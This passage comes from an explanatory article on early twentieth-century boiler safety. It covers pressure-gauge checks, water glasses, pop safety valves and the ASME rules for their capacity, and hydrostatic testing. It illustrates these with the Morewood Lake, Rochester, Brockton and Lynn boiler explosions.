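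Every comparison adds some error. If the test gauge is 1 psi out and the inspector misreads the boiler gauge by 2 psi, his result may be 3 psi out. That error is small at 112 psi, and the result does not depend on trusting the inspector's judgment. Anyone who doubts the deadweight tester can weigh its weights and measure its piston. Two inspectors who have never met can therefore expect to read nearly the same pressure on the same boiler, if each has had his gauge checked this way.

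The federal locomotive rules still use this chain. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Method of testing* (1999), the tester compares a steam gauge with an accurate test gauge or a dead-weight tester. The gauge must read within its maker's tolerance at pressures up to 25 per cent above the allowed pressure. If the tolerance is unknown, the limit is 2 per cent of full scale, or 4 psi on a dial that goes to 200. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the railroad to test each gauge every 92 days of service and whenever anyone reports that it is not working normally.

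Comparing two ordinary gauges is weaker evidence, because if they disagree the inspector cannot tell which is wrong. Rules from a 1929 handbook for locomotive inspectors, reproduced in Farm Collector, required anyone setting safety valves to use two gauges. If the gauges differed by more than 3 psi, both had to be removed and tested before the work continued.

### What a low reading does to the margin

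A gauge that reads high wastes some of the boiler's capacity. One that reads low uses up the factor of safety without the attendant knowing. The example boiler would burst, by calculation, at about 564 psi, and its limit before rounding is 112.75 psi. Suppose the gauge reads 20 psi low and the attendant keeps the needle exactly at the limit. The true pressure is 132.75 psi, and the factor of safety is

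564 ÷ 132.75 = about 4.25

instead of 5. Larger errors reduce it further.

| Gauge reads low by | True pressure | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 psi | 113 psi | 5.0 |
| 5 psi | 118 psi | 4.8 |
| 20 psi | 133 psi | 4.25 |
| 50 psi | 163 psi | 3.5 |
| 100 psi | 213 psi | 2.65 |

An error of 20 psi would not burst this boiler if the plates and seam were sound. The steel between the outer rivet holes would carry about 13,000 psi, still less than half its yield point. But if corrosion had also thinned the plate by 1/16 inch, the factor of safety would be about 3.5.

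The table assumes that the gauge is wrong by a fixed amount. If the pipe is blocked, the error grows as the pressure rises, because the needle stays low. The attendant thinks he is short of steam and builds up the fire, which makes the error larger. A safety factor of 5 can cover the small errors that a comparison with a test gauge would find, but it can't be relied on to cover this one.

### Two ways to read the water level

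The attendant reads the boiler's water level from the water glass, an upright glass tube outside the boiler that opens into the steam at the top and the water at the bottom. The pressure on the water is the same in the glass as in the boiler, so the water stands at nearly the same height in both. The water in the glass is a little cooler and denser, so it stands slightly lower, which is an error on the safe side.

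The serious errors make the water level look higher than it is. If dirt blocks the bottom connection, the water in the glass cannot drain, and the glass stays full while the boiler empties. If the top connection is blocked, the steam trapped above the water condenses and its pressure falls, so the boiler pressure pushes water up the glass from below.

The older and cruder instrument is a set of gauge cocks, small taps at different heights. The attendant opens them in turn to see whether steam or water comes out. He learns only which two cocks the water level lies between, and telling steam from water takes practice because some of the hot water flashes into steam as it leaves the tap. But gauge cocks have no glass to break, and he can use them to check a suspicious level in the water glass.

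The Code required every power boiler to have at least one water glass, with its lowest visible part at least 2 inches above the lowest safe water level. It also required three or more gauge cocks within the visible length of the glass, so the attendant could compare their readings over the same range. The builder could omit the cocks if he fitted a second glass at the same height, at least two feet from the first and with its own connections to the boiler. For existing boilers with no more than 12 inches of height above the tubes, California's Industrial Accident Commission accepted two cocks instead of three.

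A second reading is most useful when the same fault cannot spoil both. The Code required separate connections for two glasses, but it let a builder put a glass and its gauge cocks on one water column. A blockage in the pipe between the column and the boiler could then make both the glass and the cocks show the wrong level, and their agreement would falsely reassure the attendant.

Several other rules made this less likely. The pipes to the column had to be at least an inch across. The water pipe had to be brass, with a cross-shaped fitting that made it easier to clean, and there had to be a drain. Builders could not tap these pipes for steam to run other equipment, apart from a few regulators and gauges, because steam flowing through the upper pipe would lose pressure and the water in the column would rise. The Code also banned automatic shut-off valves on the glass. Such a valve protects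 the attendant if the glass breaks, but if it closes at the wrong moment, the glass shows a false level.

The drain also let the attendant test the glass quickly. He could blow the water out, close the drain and watch the water come back. If it came back slowly, something was blocking the passage. The 1929 locomotive rules in Farm Collector required the crew to blow out the glass and try the gauge cocks before every trip, and the cocks had to open without a wrench. The Code required only one pressure gauge on each boiler. The safety valve gave a rough second reading, since it should lift at a known pressure, but someone still had to decide which to trust when the two didn't match.

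### Morewood Lake

On 29 December 1910, the first day of the ice harvest, a boiler exploded at the Morewood Lake Ice Company, outside Pittsfield, Massachusetts. The boiler drove the machinery that hauled ice into the storehouse. Seventeen people died, including several who had only come into the boiler house to get warm. US Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company* reprints the local newspapers' reports of the explosion and the inquest.

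The company had bought the boiler second-hand. A state inspector, Franklin Forbush, had examined it in March and required several changes, and his certificate allowed no more than 70 psi. On 21 December the engineer, William Dunn, ordered a new safety valve without consulting Forbush. The new valve was larger than the old one and set for 80 psi, and the supplier had tested it at that pressure.

On the day before the explosion, the new valve blew off steam when the gauge read only 35 to 40 psi. Either the valve was opening at far too low a pressure or the gauge was reading about 40 psi low. The owners said that a local workshop had tested the gauge at Dunn's request and found nothing wrong, so the valve seemed to be at fault. A witness testified that he saw the fireman, George Ward, tighten the valve's compression screw by four and a half turns on Dunn's orders. A second man supported his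 account, but a third, whom he had named as present, said he had seen no such thing.

Judge Charles Burke found that the pressure had gone far above the limit because somebody had screwed the valve down. He thought the gauge had failed to show this probably because rust from the pipe underneath had clogged its stop cock. If so, the workshop was right that the gauge worked on the bench, and the fault was in its connection to the boiler. A test gauge with its own clear connection would have exposed the fault. One of Forbush's orders called for a quarter-inch connection at a place he specified. The printed order did not give its purpose, but California later set the same size for the test-gauge fitting.

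The inquest also heard that the needle jumped from 82 to 140, which might happen if rust shifted in a partly blocked passage. Burke wrote that Dunn and Ward should have realised from the gauge's behaviour that they couldn't trust it, and that Dunn should have known from the sound of the escaping steam that the pressure was well above 40 psi. Both men died in the explosion, so neither could explain what he had thought.

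Later testimony contradicted an early newspaper report that the valve was correctly set. Investigators had connected the valve to a steam line with five gauges, one of them Forbush's, and raised the pressure. They stopped at 155 psi for safety, and the valve had still not opened. All the gauges agreed except one on the main boiler, which took its pressure through a separate water pipe. In Boston, on stronger apparatus, the valve first opened at 225 psi, then at 220 and then at 200. So the pressure in the boiler could have passed 200 psi before the valve opened, though nobody knows the pressure at which the boiler burst.

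The boiler's condition makes it harder to say how much the gauge was to blame. Edward Miller, professor of steam engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cut test pieces from the shell and found the steel about as strong as he expected, but brittle. He calculated that the shell would break in tension at 649 psi, and gave a fifth of that, 130 psi, as its limit. The calculation excluded the crown sheet, the plate over the fire, which he thought was probably weaker. A mechanical engineer who visited the wreck reported thin plates and badly corroded stay bolts. Miller blamed over-pressure, but he also took the number of fragments as a sign that the boiler was generally weak. He saw nothing to suggest it had been unsafe at 70 or 80 psi.

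Burke recommended that the law require brass or another rustproof metal for every connection between a gauge and a boiler. He also wanted safety valves locked on boilers that needed a licensed engineer, with the state inspector keeping the key. Durwin, in *Sagas of the Shire*, credits the explosion and Burke's ruling with prompting stricter state boiler rules later in 1911. That September, ASME appointed its boiler committee, with Miller as a member. The Code the committee produced required brass, copper or bronze for gauge connections. The committee may not have taken this rule from Burke, since engineers already knew that iron rusts, but Miller knew how dangerous a rusty pipe could be.

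## The safety valve and the proof of its capacity

A safety valve opens without an attendant having to read a gauge and act on it. An inspector needs to know the pressure at which the valve opens and how many pounds of steam it discharges an hour. He can learn the opening pressure in a few minutes by raising steam and watching a good gauge. The discharge is much harder to judge, because a valve that is too small can open noisily at the right pressure while the boiler pressure keeps rising.

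### How a pop valve opens

In a spring-loaded valve, a coiled spring holds a disc down on a ring-shaped seat while steam pushes up from below. On a valve 2½ inches across, steam at 100 psi pushes with about 490 pounds of force. Whoever sets the valve adjusts the spring until the disc just lifts at the chosen pressure.

As the disc rises, it compresses the spring further, which increases the load. *The Locomotive Of Today*, a railway handbook, calls this a serious disadvantage. Suppose the spring must be compressed by an inch to hold 490 pounds. Lifting the disc by 0.08 inch then adds 8 per cent to the load, so a plain valve would lift that far only when the pressure reached 108 psi.

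A pop valve has a lip on the disc, outside the seat. While the valve is shut, steam presses only on the part of the disc inside the seat. Once the disc lifts slightly, the escaping steam also pushes on the lip, and the extra force throws the valve open and holds it open until the pressure has dropped somewhat below the opening pressure. Engineers call this drop the blowdown and adjust it with a ring that changes how the steam escapes from under the lip. *Consolidated Pop Safety Valves* (1909), a catalogue from the maker Consolidated Safety Valve Company, traces the pop valve to one such device, the Richardson ring.

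In the 1914 Code, ASME accepted only pop valves with direct springs. It limited the blowdown to 6 psi for boilers working between 100 and 200 psi, so a valve that opened at 100 psi had to close by 94 psi. It also prohibited using a spring at more than 10 per cent above or below its design pressure. If the spring at Morewood Lake was made for 80 psi, this rule would have limited its setting to 88 psi. Investigators found that the valve first opened at 225 psi.

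Other rules kept the steam's path clear. They prohibited stop valves between the boiler and the safety valve, and on the discharge pipe. The seat and disc had to be made of a metal other than iron or steel, which could rust and stick. Each valve also needed a device for lifting the disc by hand. Lifting the disc showed that it could move freely, but not the pressure at which steam would lift it.

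### Sizing a valve by the grate

Under an older rule, inspectors chose a valve by the area of the grate, where the fuel burns. The federal board that supervised steamboat inspection called for one square inch of valve area for every two square feet of grate, Farm Collector reports. A bigger grate generally means more steam, and anyone with a ruler could check both areas.

But the steam has to escape through the narrow gap around the rim of the disc, whose size depends on the valve's diameter and how far the disc lifts. One 4-inch valve has the same area as four 2-inch valves, so the rule treated the two arrangements as equal, but at the same lift the single valve gives only half the opening.

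Grate area was also a poor guide to how much steam the boiler made, because a strong draught burns more coal on the same grate. The federal marine rule of 1904 used the weight of water evaporated instead. According to Marine Review's *Safety Valves for Marine Boilers* (1909), this did not help the inspector, because he had no way to find the true rate of evaporation, which could rise well above the figure used in the calculation.

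The 1904 rule also assumed that every valve lifted 1/32 of its diameter, or ⅛ inch for a 4-inch valve. Engineers already knew that lift mattered. Benjamin's *Proper Diameter For Safety Valve In Inches* listed lift, pressure and the quantity of steam as the things that determine a valve's size. But how far the valves on sale actually lifted was still an open question.

### Seven valves of the same size

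The Consolidated Safety Valve Company measured each valve's lift to a thousandth of an inch while the valve was blowing, using a rod that connected the spindle to a micrometer and a recording gauge. It tested seven makes of 4-inch stationary valve at 200 psi and found lifts from 0.031 to 0.137 inch. The largest opening had more than three times the area of the smallest, but the official rules gave all seven valves the same rating. Only one valve reached the ⅛-inch lift assumed in the marine rule.

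The company then measured the discharge of its own valves at Barberton, Ohio. It sent all the steam from a 373-horsepower boiler through one valve at a time and used calibrated tanks to measure the water fed into the boiler. As long as the water level ended where it began, the weight of water fed in equalled the weight of steam discharged. The company ran 29 tests, most lasting three hours.

It compared the results with Napier's formula, which engineers used for steam escaping through an opening. The formula gives the flow in pounds per second as the absolute pressure times the area of the opening, divided by 70. Absolute pressure is gauge pressure plus about 14.7 psi for the atmosphere. In a valve with a seat sloping at 45°, the gap is about 0.707 times the lift, so the area of the opening is about 2.22 × *D* × *L*, where *D* is the diameter and *L* the lift, both in inches. Over an hour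 this gives

*E* = 114 × *L* × *P* × *D*,

where *E* is the discharge in pounds and *P* the absolute pressure. The Barberton tests gave 105 in place of 114, about 8 per cent less than the theory. A loss of this kind was no surprise. *Modern Steam Practice* quotes a committee of Scottish engineers and shipbuilders who allowed 14 per cent for the reduced flow through a square-edged opening.

Marine Review applied the measured lifts to a ship's boiler that made 11,400 pounds of steam an hour at 150 psi absolute. The 1904 rule required one valve about 4½ inches across. The rule proposed after the tests, which used an average lift of 3/32 inch, required two 4-inch valves. By the company's formula, the single valve at that lift would pass about 6,600 pounds an hour, less than 60 per cent of what the boiler made.

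ASME took up safety valves in February 1909, with papers by Frederic Whyte and Philip Darling. Lovekin, Ashton and colleagues (1909) responded in the 22-page *Discussion*. The respondents included Edward Miller, who later examined the Morewood Lake boiler.

Engineers also disagreed about what a safety valve was for. Farm Collector's *The Steam Engine Safety Valve* quotes a definition from ASME's proceedings of 1909, in which the valve signals that the boiler has reached the highest permissible pressure and needs more water or less fuel. If the valve is an alarm, the amount of steam it discharges matters less, because the attendant brings the pressure down. Consolidated wanted valves that could release all the steam the boiler made under the worst conditions, whether or not anybody responded.

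The company had a commercial interest in rules that counted lift. By its own formula, the discharge it guaranteed for its redesigned 4-inch valve at 200 psi implies a lift of about 0.14 inch, roughly equal to the highest lift among the seven makes. That is a reason to treat its comparison, which did not name the makers, with caution. But competitors could measure their own valves, and Napier's formula gave nearly the same discharge without using any of the company's tests.

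### The 6 per cent rule

ASME decided that the valves must protect the boiler without the attendant's help. They had to discharge all the steam the boiler could generate without letting the pressure rise more than 6 per cent above the maximum allowable working pressure. In a boiler limited to 100 psi, the pressure could therefore reach 106 psi, which would reduce a factor of safety of 5 to about 4.7. At least one valve had to open at or below the maximum allowable working pressure, and any others could open at up to 3 per cent above it.

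The Code used a boiler's heating surface, the area of metal exposed to the hot gases, to estimate how much steam the boiler could make. Each square foot counted for 6 pounds of steam an hour in a water-tube boiler, where the water is inside the tubes, and 5 pounds in other power boilers, including fire-tube boilers, where the hot gas is inside the tubes.

A fire-tube boiler with 1,000 square feet of heating surface therefore needs valves that can pass 5,000 pounds an hour. ASME's table of discharges, Table 8 in the Code, gives these figures for 2½-inch valves with 45° seats at 100 psi:

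| Lift | One valve (pounds an hour) | Two valves (pounds an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 inch | 1,258 | 2,516 |
| 0.06 inch | 1,887 | 3,774 |
| 0.08 inch | 2,516 | 5,032 |

This boiler needs at least two valves, because the Code allowed a single valve only where one of 3 inches or less was enough, and the table lists a capacity of at most 3,774 pounds for a 3-inch valve. Two valves are enough if they lift 0.08 inch, but if they lift only half as far, half the steam cannot escape.

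The margin in the last row is only 32 pounds. The table's figures are about 110 × *L* × *P* × *D*, which is between the theoretical result and the one from Barberton. With Consolidated's coefficient of 105, the two valves would pass about 4,820 pounds at 100 psi, which is too little. At 106 psi they would pass about 5,070 pounds, so they could still just hold the pressure within the limit.

### What the marks on the valve showed

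Each valve had to carry its maker's name or trademark, its diameter and type of seat, the pressure at which it opened, its lift, and the pounds of steam it discharged per hour at that pressure. An inspector could measure the diameter with the valve off the boiler and check the opening pressure with a test gauge. He could use the diameter, lift and pressure to work out whether the stamped discharge was plausible. Measuring the lift took apparatus like Consolidated's, which few inspectors are likely to have carried.

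ASME protected owners from some inflated claims by not counting any stamped discharge above the highest figure in its table. In 1909 Consolidated guaranteed its 2½-inch valve for 3,620 pounds an hour at 100 psi, but under the Code an owner could have counted only 2,516. The limit was hard on makers whose valves did lift further, but it kept a boiler's safety from depending on the largest number a maker was willing to stamp. It did not help with a valve that was stamped for a lift of 0.08 inch and actually lifted 0.04, because the stamped figure would look ordinary.

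The Code defined the letters "A S M E Std" on a valve as the manufacturer's guarantee that he had followed the Code's details of construction, though they looked like the society's approval. Nobody from ASME had to see the valve or measure its discharge. The guarantee gave a buyer a named firm to hold responsible if the valve turned out to be wrong.

### Three ways to check a boiler's valves

The heating-surface rule was an estimate, since a stronger fire can make more steam from the same surface. According to Farm Collector, Ohio later raised the requirement from 5 to 7 pounds of steam per square foot, which would be 7,000 pounds for the 1,000-square-foot boiler. ASME let an owner or inspector use any one of three checks to determine whether a boiler needed more valve capacity.

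In an accumulation test, the inspector closes every steam outlet except the safety valves, the fireman forces the fires as hard as he can, and both watch the gauge. The valves pass if the pressure rises no more than 6 per cent above the limit. Because the test uses the actual valves on the actual boiler, it can catch a valve that lifts less than its stamp indicates. But the result depends on that day's coal and draught and on how hard the fireman works. If the valves are too small, the test also produces the over-pressure they are supposed to prevent, so somebody has to be ready to stop it.

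Closing the outlets can also change how much steam the boiler makes. Exhaust steam from a locomotive's cylinders creates its strongest draught, so the boiler makes the most steam when the throttle is open and the engine is using some of that steam. The Consolidated Safety Valve Company therefore sized locomotive valves from service trials, changing the valves until one could just handle the most steam the boiler produced.

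The fuel calculation starts from the most coal the furnace can burn in an hour. ASME's table pairs a discharge of 2,516 pounds of steam with 3,690,000 Btu of fuel heat, or about 1,467 Btu per pound. That ratio is about right if making a pound of steam takes 1,100 Btu and three-quarters of the fuel's heat reaches the water. The two valves in the example can therefore discharge the steam made from 7,380,000 Btu an hour, the heat in about 570 pounds of coal at 13,000 Btu a pound. If the fireman could burn 700 pounds, the boiler would make about 6,200 pounds of steam, and the valves would be too small even though they satisfied the heating-surface rule.

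The feedwater measurement uses the method of the Barberton tests. If the pump puts 15,000 pounds of water into a boiler over three hours of hard firing and the level does not change, the boiler has made 5,000 pounds of steam an hour. A small change in level matters more in a short test. An inch of hot water over a surface of 80 square feet weighs about 370 pounds, which is more than 7 per cent of the steam made in one hour but 2½ per cent of the steam made in three.

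The fuel and feedwater checks measure only how much steam the boiler produces. The inspector compares that amount with the discharge capacity stamped on the valves, so neither check can reveal that the stamp is wrong.

### Independent tests of discharge

In 1935 Carl Myers hired a laboratory at Ohio State University to measure the discharge of safety valves. Myers was a founder of the National Board, the association of state boiler inspection officials. The university did this work for 37 years, and the National Board opened its own laboratory in 1974. Ball (2021), in *Celebrating NBBI Milestones*, says that ASME added design testing for safety valves to its Code after the Ohio State tests began. Neither account gives Myers's reason for hiring the laboratory. The most likely reason is that until then the firm selling a valve had supplied the discharge figure stamped on it, and inspectors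 could seldom check that figure.

A later version of the ASME rules on file with the Wisconsin Legislature limits the pressure during a capacity test to 3 per cent or 2 psi above the set pressure, whichever is greater. A higher pressure would push more steam through the valve and make its capacity look greater than it was.

For heating boilers, another rule on file with the Wisconsin Legislature lets a maker submit three valves of the same size and design. The maker may stamp a capacity of no more than 90 per cent of their average discharge, and each valve's discharge must be within 5 per cent of that average. The maker may replace a valve that falls outside that range, but must test two more in its place and average all four, which makes it harder to get a good result by swapping out one bad valve.

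These tests showed what a design could do, but not whether the factory kept making it the same way. ASME added tests of production samples in 1976. Ball reports that randomly selected valves from each manufacturing or assembly site are now tested every six years. The National Board also uses its own laboratory as the standard for comparing others, with about 21 such tests a year. The definitions for calculating capacity in National Board (2022) still include diameter, lift and pressure, as the Code did, but add a certified coefficient to allow for the difference between theoretical and actual flow.

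Even under this system, a certified valve can leave the factory with the wrong setting. After complaints from owners of historical steam engines, Ohio's chief boiler inspector asked the National Board to test five new valves. Farm Collector reports that one stamped 165 psi opened at 148.8 psi and one stamped 150 psi opened at 164.5 psi, although the tolerance was 3 per cent. The other three opened at about the right pressure, but all five had too much blowdown. Five valves from a dispute are weak evidence about valves in general.

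### When valve and gauge disagree, and when they agree

If a valve stamped 100 psi opens when the gauge reads 80, at least one of them is wrong. At Morewood Lake people blamed the valve, but the judge blamed a clogged connection to the gauge. An owner with one of the bad Ohio valves might have made the opposite mistake and blamed an old but accurate gauge. Farm Collector warns against assuming a new valve is right and advises checking the gauge on a dead-weight tester. A test gauge on the boiler would also show which is wrong. Adjusting the valve to match the gauge would only hide the disagreement.

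Agreement between the safety valve and the boiler's gauge is good evidence only if somebody set the valve with a different gauge. Suppose the boiler's gauge reads 20 psi low and the attendant uses it to set the valve at 112 psi. The valve will open at a true pressure of 132 psi, and the two instruments will agree every time. If the pressure then rises another 6 per cent while the valve is blowing, the example boiler will reach about 140 psi, which leaves a factor of safety of 4 against its calculated bursting pressure of 564 psi.

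## The hydrostatic test and the cracks it missed

A boiler with an accurate gauge and a large enough safety valve can still burst at its working pressure if the metal has weakened. The hydrostatic test checks for this by using cold water instead of steam to raise the boiler above its working pressure while the inspector looks for leaks and bulges.

### Why the test uses water

Cold water is safe to test with because it hardly compresses. At 168 psi it shrinks by about one part in 1,900, so it stores very little energy. In the example boiler, the water and the slightly stretched shell together hold roughly 20 foot-pounds for each cubic foot of water, enough to lift a 20-pound weight one foot. Thurston estimated that a cubic foot of hot water at 60 to 70 psi holds as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. If a seam opens during the test, the cold water doesn't flash into steam, and a 16-foot-long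 boiler of the example's diameter loses its pressure once about three gallons have run out.

Trapped air would make the test more dangerous, since a cubic foot of air stores over a thousand times as much energy as a cubic foot of water at the same pressure. The 1916 orders of the California Industrial Accident Commission required the owner to fill the boiler up to the stop valve, which leaves little room for air. The owner also had to blank off any pipe to a neighbouring boiler under steam, unless the pipe had two stop valves with an open drain between them.

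The 1914 Code required every completed power boiler to be hydrostatically tested at one and a half times its maximum allowable working pressure. For a boiler limited to 112 psi, the test pressure was 168 psi. The tester had to control the pump to keep the pressure within 6 per cent of that figure, so the pressure in this boiler could not exceed about 178 psi during the test.

The safety valves would open long before the boiler reached test pressure, so the tester had to remove them or hold each disc down with a clamp. The Code prohibited screwing down the spring to keep a valve shut. A tester who did that and forgot to reset the spring would send the boiler into service with a valve like the one at Morewood Lake.

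### What a pass proves

With a factor of safety of 5, the stress at the weakest part of the seam is 20 per cent of the breaking strength when the boiler is in service and 30 per cent when it is under test. The yield point of boiler steel had to be at least 50 per cent of its breaking strength, so the test should not permanently stretch a sound boiler.

Passing the test proves little about the factor of 5. A boiler that holds 168 psi would burst at some higher pressure, so the tester learns only that the factor was at least 1.5 on the day, with the metal cold and the load steady. The example boiler's calculated bursting pressure when new is 564 psi, so its seam could lose 70 per cent of its strength and still pass.

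The hydrostatic test is still useful because a missing rivet, a badly fitted tube or a plate much thinner than the drawing would probably cause a leak or bulge, and it is safer to find these faults in the boiler shop than in a factory full of people. But the evidence for the factor of 5 comes from the breaking tests at the mill and the arithmetic. The hydrostatic test only checks that nothing has gone badly wrong between the mill and the finished boiler.

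Somebody has to burst a boiler to demonstrate a factor of 5 by pressure alone. The Code used this method for a few parts whose strength was hard to calculate. A maker could leave the stays out of certain small drum heads if he tested a boiler or section of the same construction to destruction and showed a factor of at least 5. A cast-iron header, the box that joins the tubes of some water-tube boilers, had to withstand at least 1,200 psi in a destructive test, though no boiler with such headers was allowed to work above 160 psi. Bursting a sample measured the strength of the design. Every new header then had to pass a test at 400 psi with its tubes attached, which screened the individual castings.

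### Water pressure or a man with a hammer

Engineers had long disagreed about whether to rely on the hydrostatic test for boilers already in service. Those in favor argued that it loaded the whole vessel, including places no inspector could reach, and that it took little skill to judge, since anyone present could see whether the gauge needle held steady. This probably explains why American state and city laws of the 1860s chose it.

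The argument for internal examination began with boilers that had passed a water test but were still dangerous. Corrosion could leave a plate strong enough to pass one cold test but too thin for another year of use. An inspector inside the shell could see pitting and furrows long before they removed 70 per cent of the plate's strength. He could also tap the plates and stays to find thin or cracked parts, which usually give a duller note than sound metal. But his examination was limited to the parts he could reach, and the tapping depended on how well he could hear the difference.

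Some engineers also feared that the test damaged boilers. The calculated stress is too low to damage a new boiler tested at one and a half times its working pressure, but the fear was reasonable for old boilers. If corrosion has reduced the factor of safety to 3 and the inspector tests at twice the working pressure, the stress reaches two-thirds of the breaking strength, which may be well past the yield point. A crack increases the risk because the stress at its tip is far above the average. The test may deepen the crack without breaking through, and the boiler is then certified even though the test has weakened it. However, a crack that grows at a test pressure of 168 psi was already dangerous at a working pressure of 112 psi, and a pass does at least set a limit on how deep the crack can be.

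California favored internal examination. Its orders called for a yearly inspection inside and out, with a hydrostatic test only "if necessary". The test pressure had to be between one and one and a half times the allowed pressure and could not overshoot by more than 2 per cent. Only a certified inspector could take a boiler above the pressure on its certificate. These tight limits suggest that the drafters took the fear of damage seriously.

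For an internal examination, the owner had to drain and wash the boiler, take off the covers and plugs, and cool and clean the furnace. The Code required most fire-tube boilers more than 40 inches across to have a manhole in the upper part so the inspector could get in. An oval manhole had to measure at least 11 by 15 inches or 10 by 16. Smaller boilers could have a handhole instead, which let the inspector look in but not enter.

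The Code required builders to drill holes in two kinds of boiler parts so that hidden faults could be found. Staybolts hold the flat plates of a firebox to the shell around it, and they tend to break out of sight, near the outer plate. On all but small boilers, the builder had to drill a narrow hole into the outer end of each bolt, reaching half an inch past the inside of the plate, so that a bolt that cracked there would leak. Corrugated furnaces had to have a hole with a removable plug so that an inspector could measure the thickness of the metal.

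### A crack between two plates

No such device existed for the lengthwise seam of a lap-jointed boiler. In a lap joint the edge of one plate lies on top of the other, so the two plates pull along lines a plate's thickness apart. Under pressure, this offset bends the joint and brings the plates closer into line. If the joint were perfectly stiff, the bending stress at the edge of the overlap would be three times the average stress in the plate. A real joint turns a little, which reduces the bending stress. Still, in a 72-inch shell of ⅜-inch plate at 100 psi, the average stress is 9,600 psi and bending could add nearly 29,000 psi. The usual calculation of joint efficiency leaves out this bending stress.

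The bending stretches each plate most on the face pressed against the other, so cracks start there. Each rise and fall of the pressure can drive them deeper. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, in Hartford Steam Boiler's magazine The Locomotive (1905), explains why inspectors could not find such cracks. The inner plate covers any crack in the outer one, and the outside surface looks perfect until the crack comes through. The crack doesn't leak until it comes through or runs into a rivet hole, and by then it may have cut deeply into several feet of plate.

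Hartford Steam Boiler had known of the problem for years. On 22 November 1897 a boiler exploded at the Graves Elevator Works in Rochester, New York, killing the fireman and Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector. According to American Machinist, Shields was on a routine visit to check the gauges and valves and had been in the room for no more than five minutes. The boiler was four years old and running at its usual 90 psi. Before it was built, strips from the edges of its plates had been thoroughly tested and had passed.

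J. M. Allen, the company's president, wrote that the cause was a crack hidden in the lap, and that only cutting the boiler to pieces would have revealed it. Allen had a reason to say so, because the company had inspected the boiler. But he also reported several similar cases, and the magazine had twice published an article about one of them. That boiler was in service and seemed in good condition when somebody cut a piece from its seam. When the metal was broken along the cracks, the surface was almost entirely black, which meant that the cracks were old. The metal had still been holding only at small bright spots every two or three inches.

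The article attributed the cracks to the way boilermakers shaped the plate. Bending rolls cannot grip the last five or six inches of a plate, so that end stays nearly flat. To close the joint, one man held a sledgehammer against the projecting edge while another struck the shell from inside, usually with the steel cold. This could strain the metal past its yield point where the joint would later flex. The remedy was to bend both ends of the plate gradually before rolling it.

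Other boiler explosions showed the same pattern. *1905 Lap Joint Boiler Explosion* (2010), an online discussion, quotes the magazine's report of an old fracture about five feet long that touched a rivet hole only at its end. *Lap Joint Explosions*, an Australian paper on two burst boilers, found that both cracks began inside the joint, one running outwards and the other inwards. Test pieces from the broken plate of one boiler were of satisfactory quality, so good results from the steel mill did not protect against this kind of failure.

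### Brockton, 1905

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion brought down a large part of the building, trapping or throwing down about 200 of the 400 people at work, and the wreckage caught fire within minutes. The magazine The Locomotive reported 58 dead and 117 injured. ASME's history of the Code gives the same numbers but dates the explosion to 10 March. The Locomotive's date is more reliable because its report appeared the next month and gives the day as a Monday, which matches only the 20th. Some later accounts put the injured at 150, possibly because they include slight injuries.

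The boiler was 72 inches across and 17 feet long, of ⅜-inch plate with double-riveted lap seams. Hartford Steam Boiler had inspected it in the maker's shop in October 1891, when the boiler withstood a hydrostatic test at 150 psi, and had insured and inspected it ever since. On 28 December 1904 the company's inspector examined the inside, found no defects and pronounced it safe. The boiler took over from the factory's larger one on 19 March and exploded the next morning. As far as the records and the employees' testimony showed, nobody had lit a fire under it between the inspection and 19 March.

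Investigators found the boiler's fusible plug whole, so low water was not the cause. The plug is a fitting filled with tin or a similar metal that melts if the water no longer covers it. The lengthwise seam had torn open in the rearmost ring of plates, and the rest of the boiler flew 211 feet. The outer plate of the torn seam had a crack where it lapped over the inner plate.

At the inquest on 29 March, five inspectors, two from the state and three from insurance companies, testified about lap-seam boilers. They agreed that no known test could find such a crack. The district attorney said he had no evidence that anyone was criminally responsible, and that moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised this type of boiler.

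All five experts inspected boilers for a living, so they shared an interest in this conclusion. The Rochester explosion supports them on looking and tapping, but it is less clear whether their conclusion holds for the hydrostatic test. The Locomotive conceded only for the sake of argument that the crack existed in December. But the boiler then stood idle for eleven weeks, with no pressure in it to deepen a crack. Unless the strain of one firing-up did nearly all the damage, the seam must have been almost as weak when the inspector passed it as when it exploded.

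By a rough calculation, a second water test at 150 psi in December would probably have broken the seam, releasing cold water into an empty boiler room. If the seam originally had 70 per cent of the strength of the plate, a plausible figure for a double-riveted lap joint, and the steel's strength was 55,000 psi, the new boiler would have burst at about 400 psi. If 150 psi was one and a half times its working pressure, it ran at 100 psi. Bursting at that pressure in March would mean the seam had lost three-quarters of its strength, and it had probably lost enough by December to fail at 150 psi.

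The seam might have passed the same test a year or two earlier. It would hold at 150 psi as long as it kept about 38 per cent of its original strength, and nobody knew how quickly such cracks grew. The 1891 test was done on a new boiler, so it could not detect damage that happened later. To rely on the hydrostatic test, an owner would have had to repeat it often enough to catch each crack after the seam became too weak to hold 150 psi but before it became too weak to hold 100. Each repeat would also have loaded cracks that were not yet deep enough to fail.

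### Lynn, 1906

Shortly before seven in the morning on 6 December 1906, a boiler exploded at the P. J. Harney shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts. The resulting fire destroyed six factories, nine houses and a railway station. About 50 people were inside the Harney factory, and nearly all got out. The Boston Globe's *Nearly a Holocaust in Lynn* (1906) reports that the factory employed about 600 people, most of whom had not yet arrived.

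An insurance company had regularly inspected this boiler too, and because it was insured, it was exempt from state inspection. The engineer said the gauge had not shown too much pressure. That afternoon a state building inspector, A. J. Cheney, said he thought a seam had been defective and that only a very thorough inspection could have found the defect. He formed this opinion within hours of the explosion, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

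Deputy Neal of the state police concluded that his department should inspect every boiler, since insurance companies did not have to pay for loss of life. His criticism of the insurers' incentives was fair, but a state inspector would have used the same lamp and hammer, and two state inspectors had testified after Brockton that these tools could not find the crack. If the Lynn boiler failed in the same way, a state inspection would not have prevented it.

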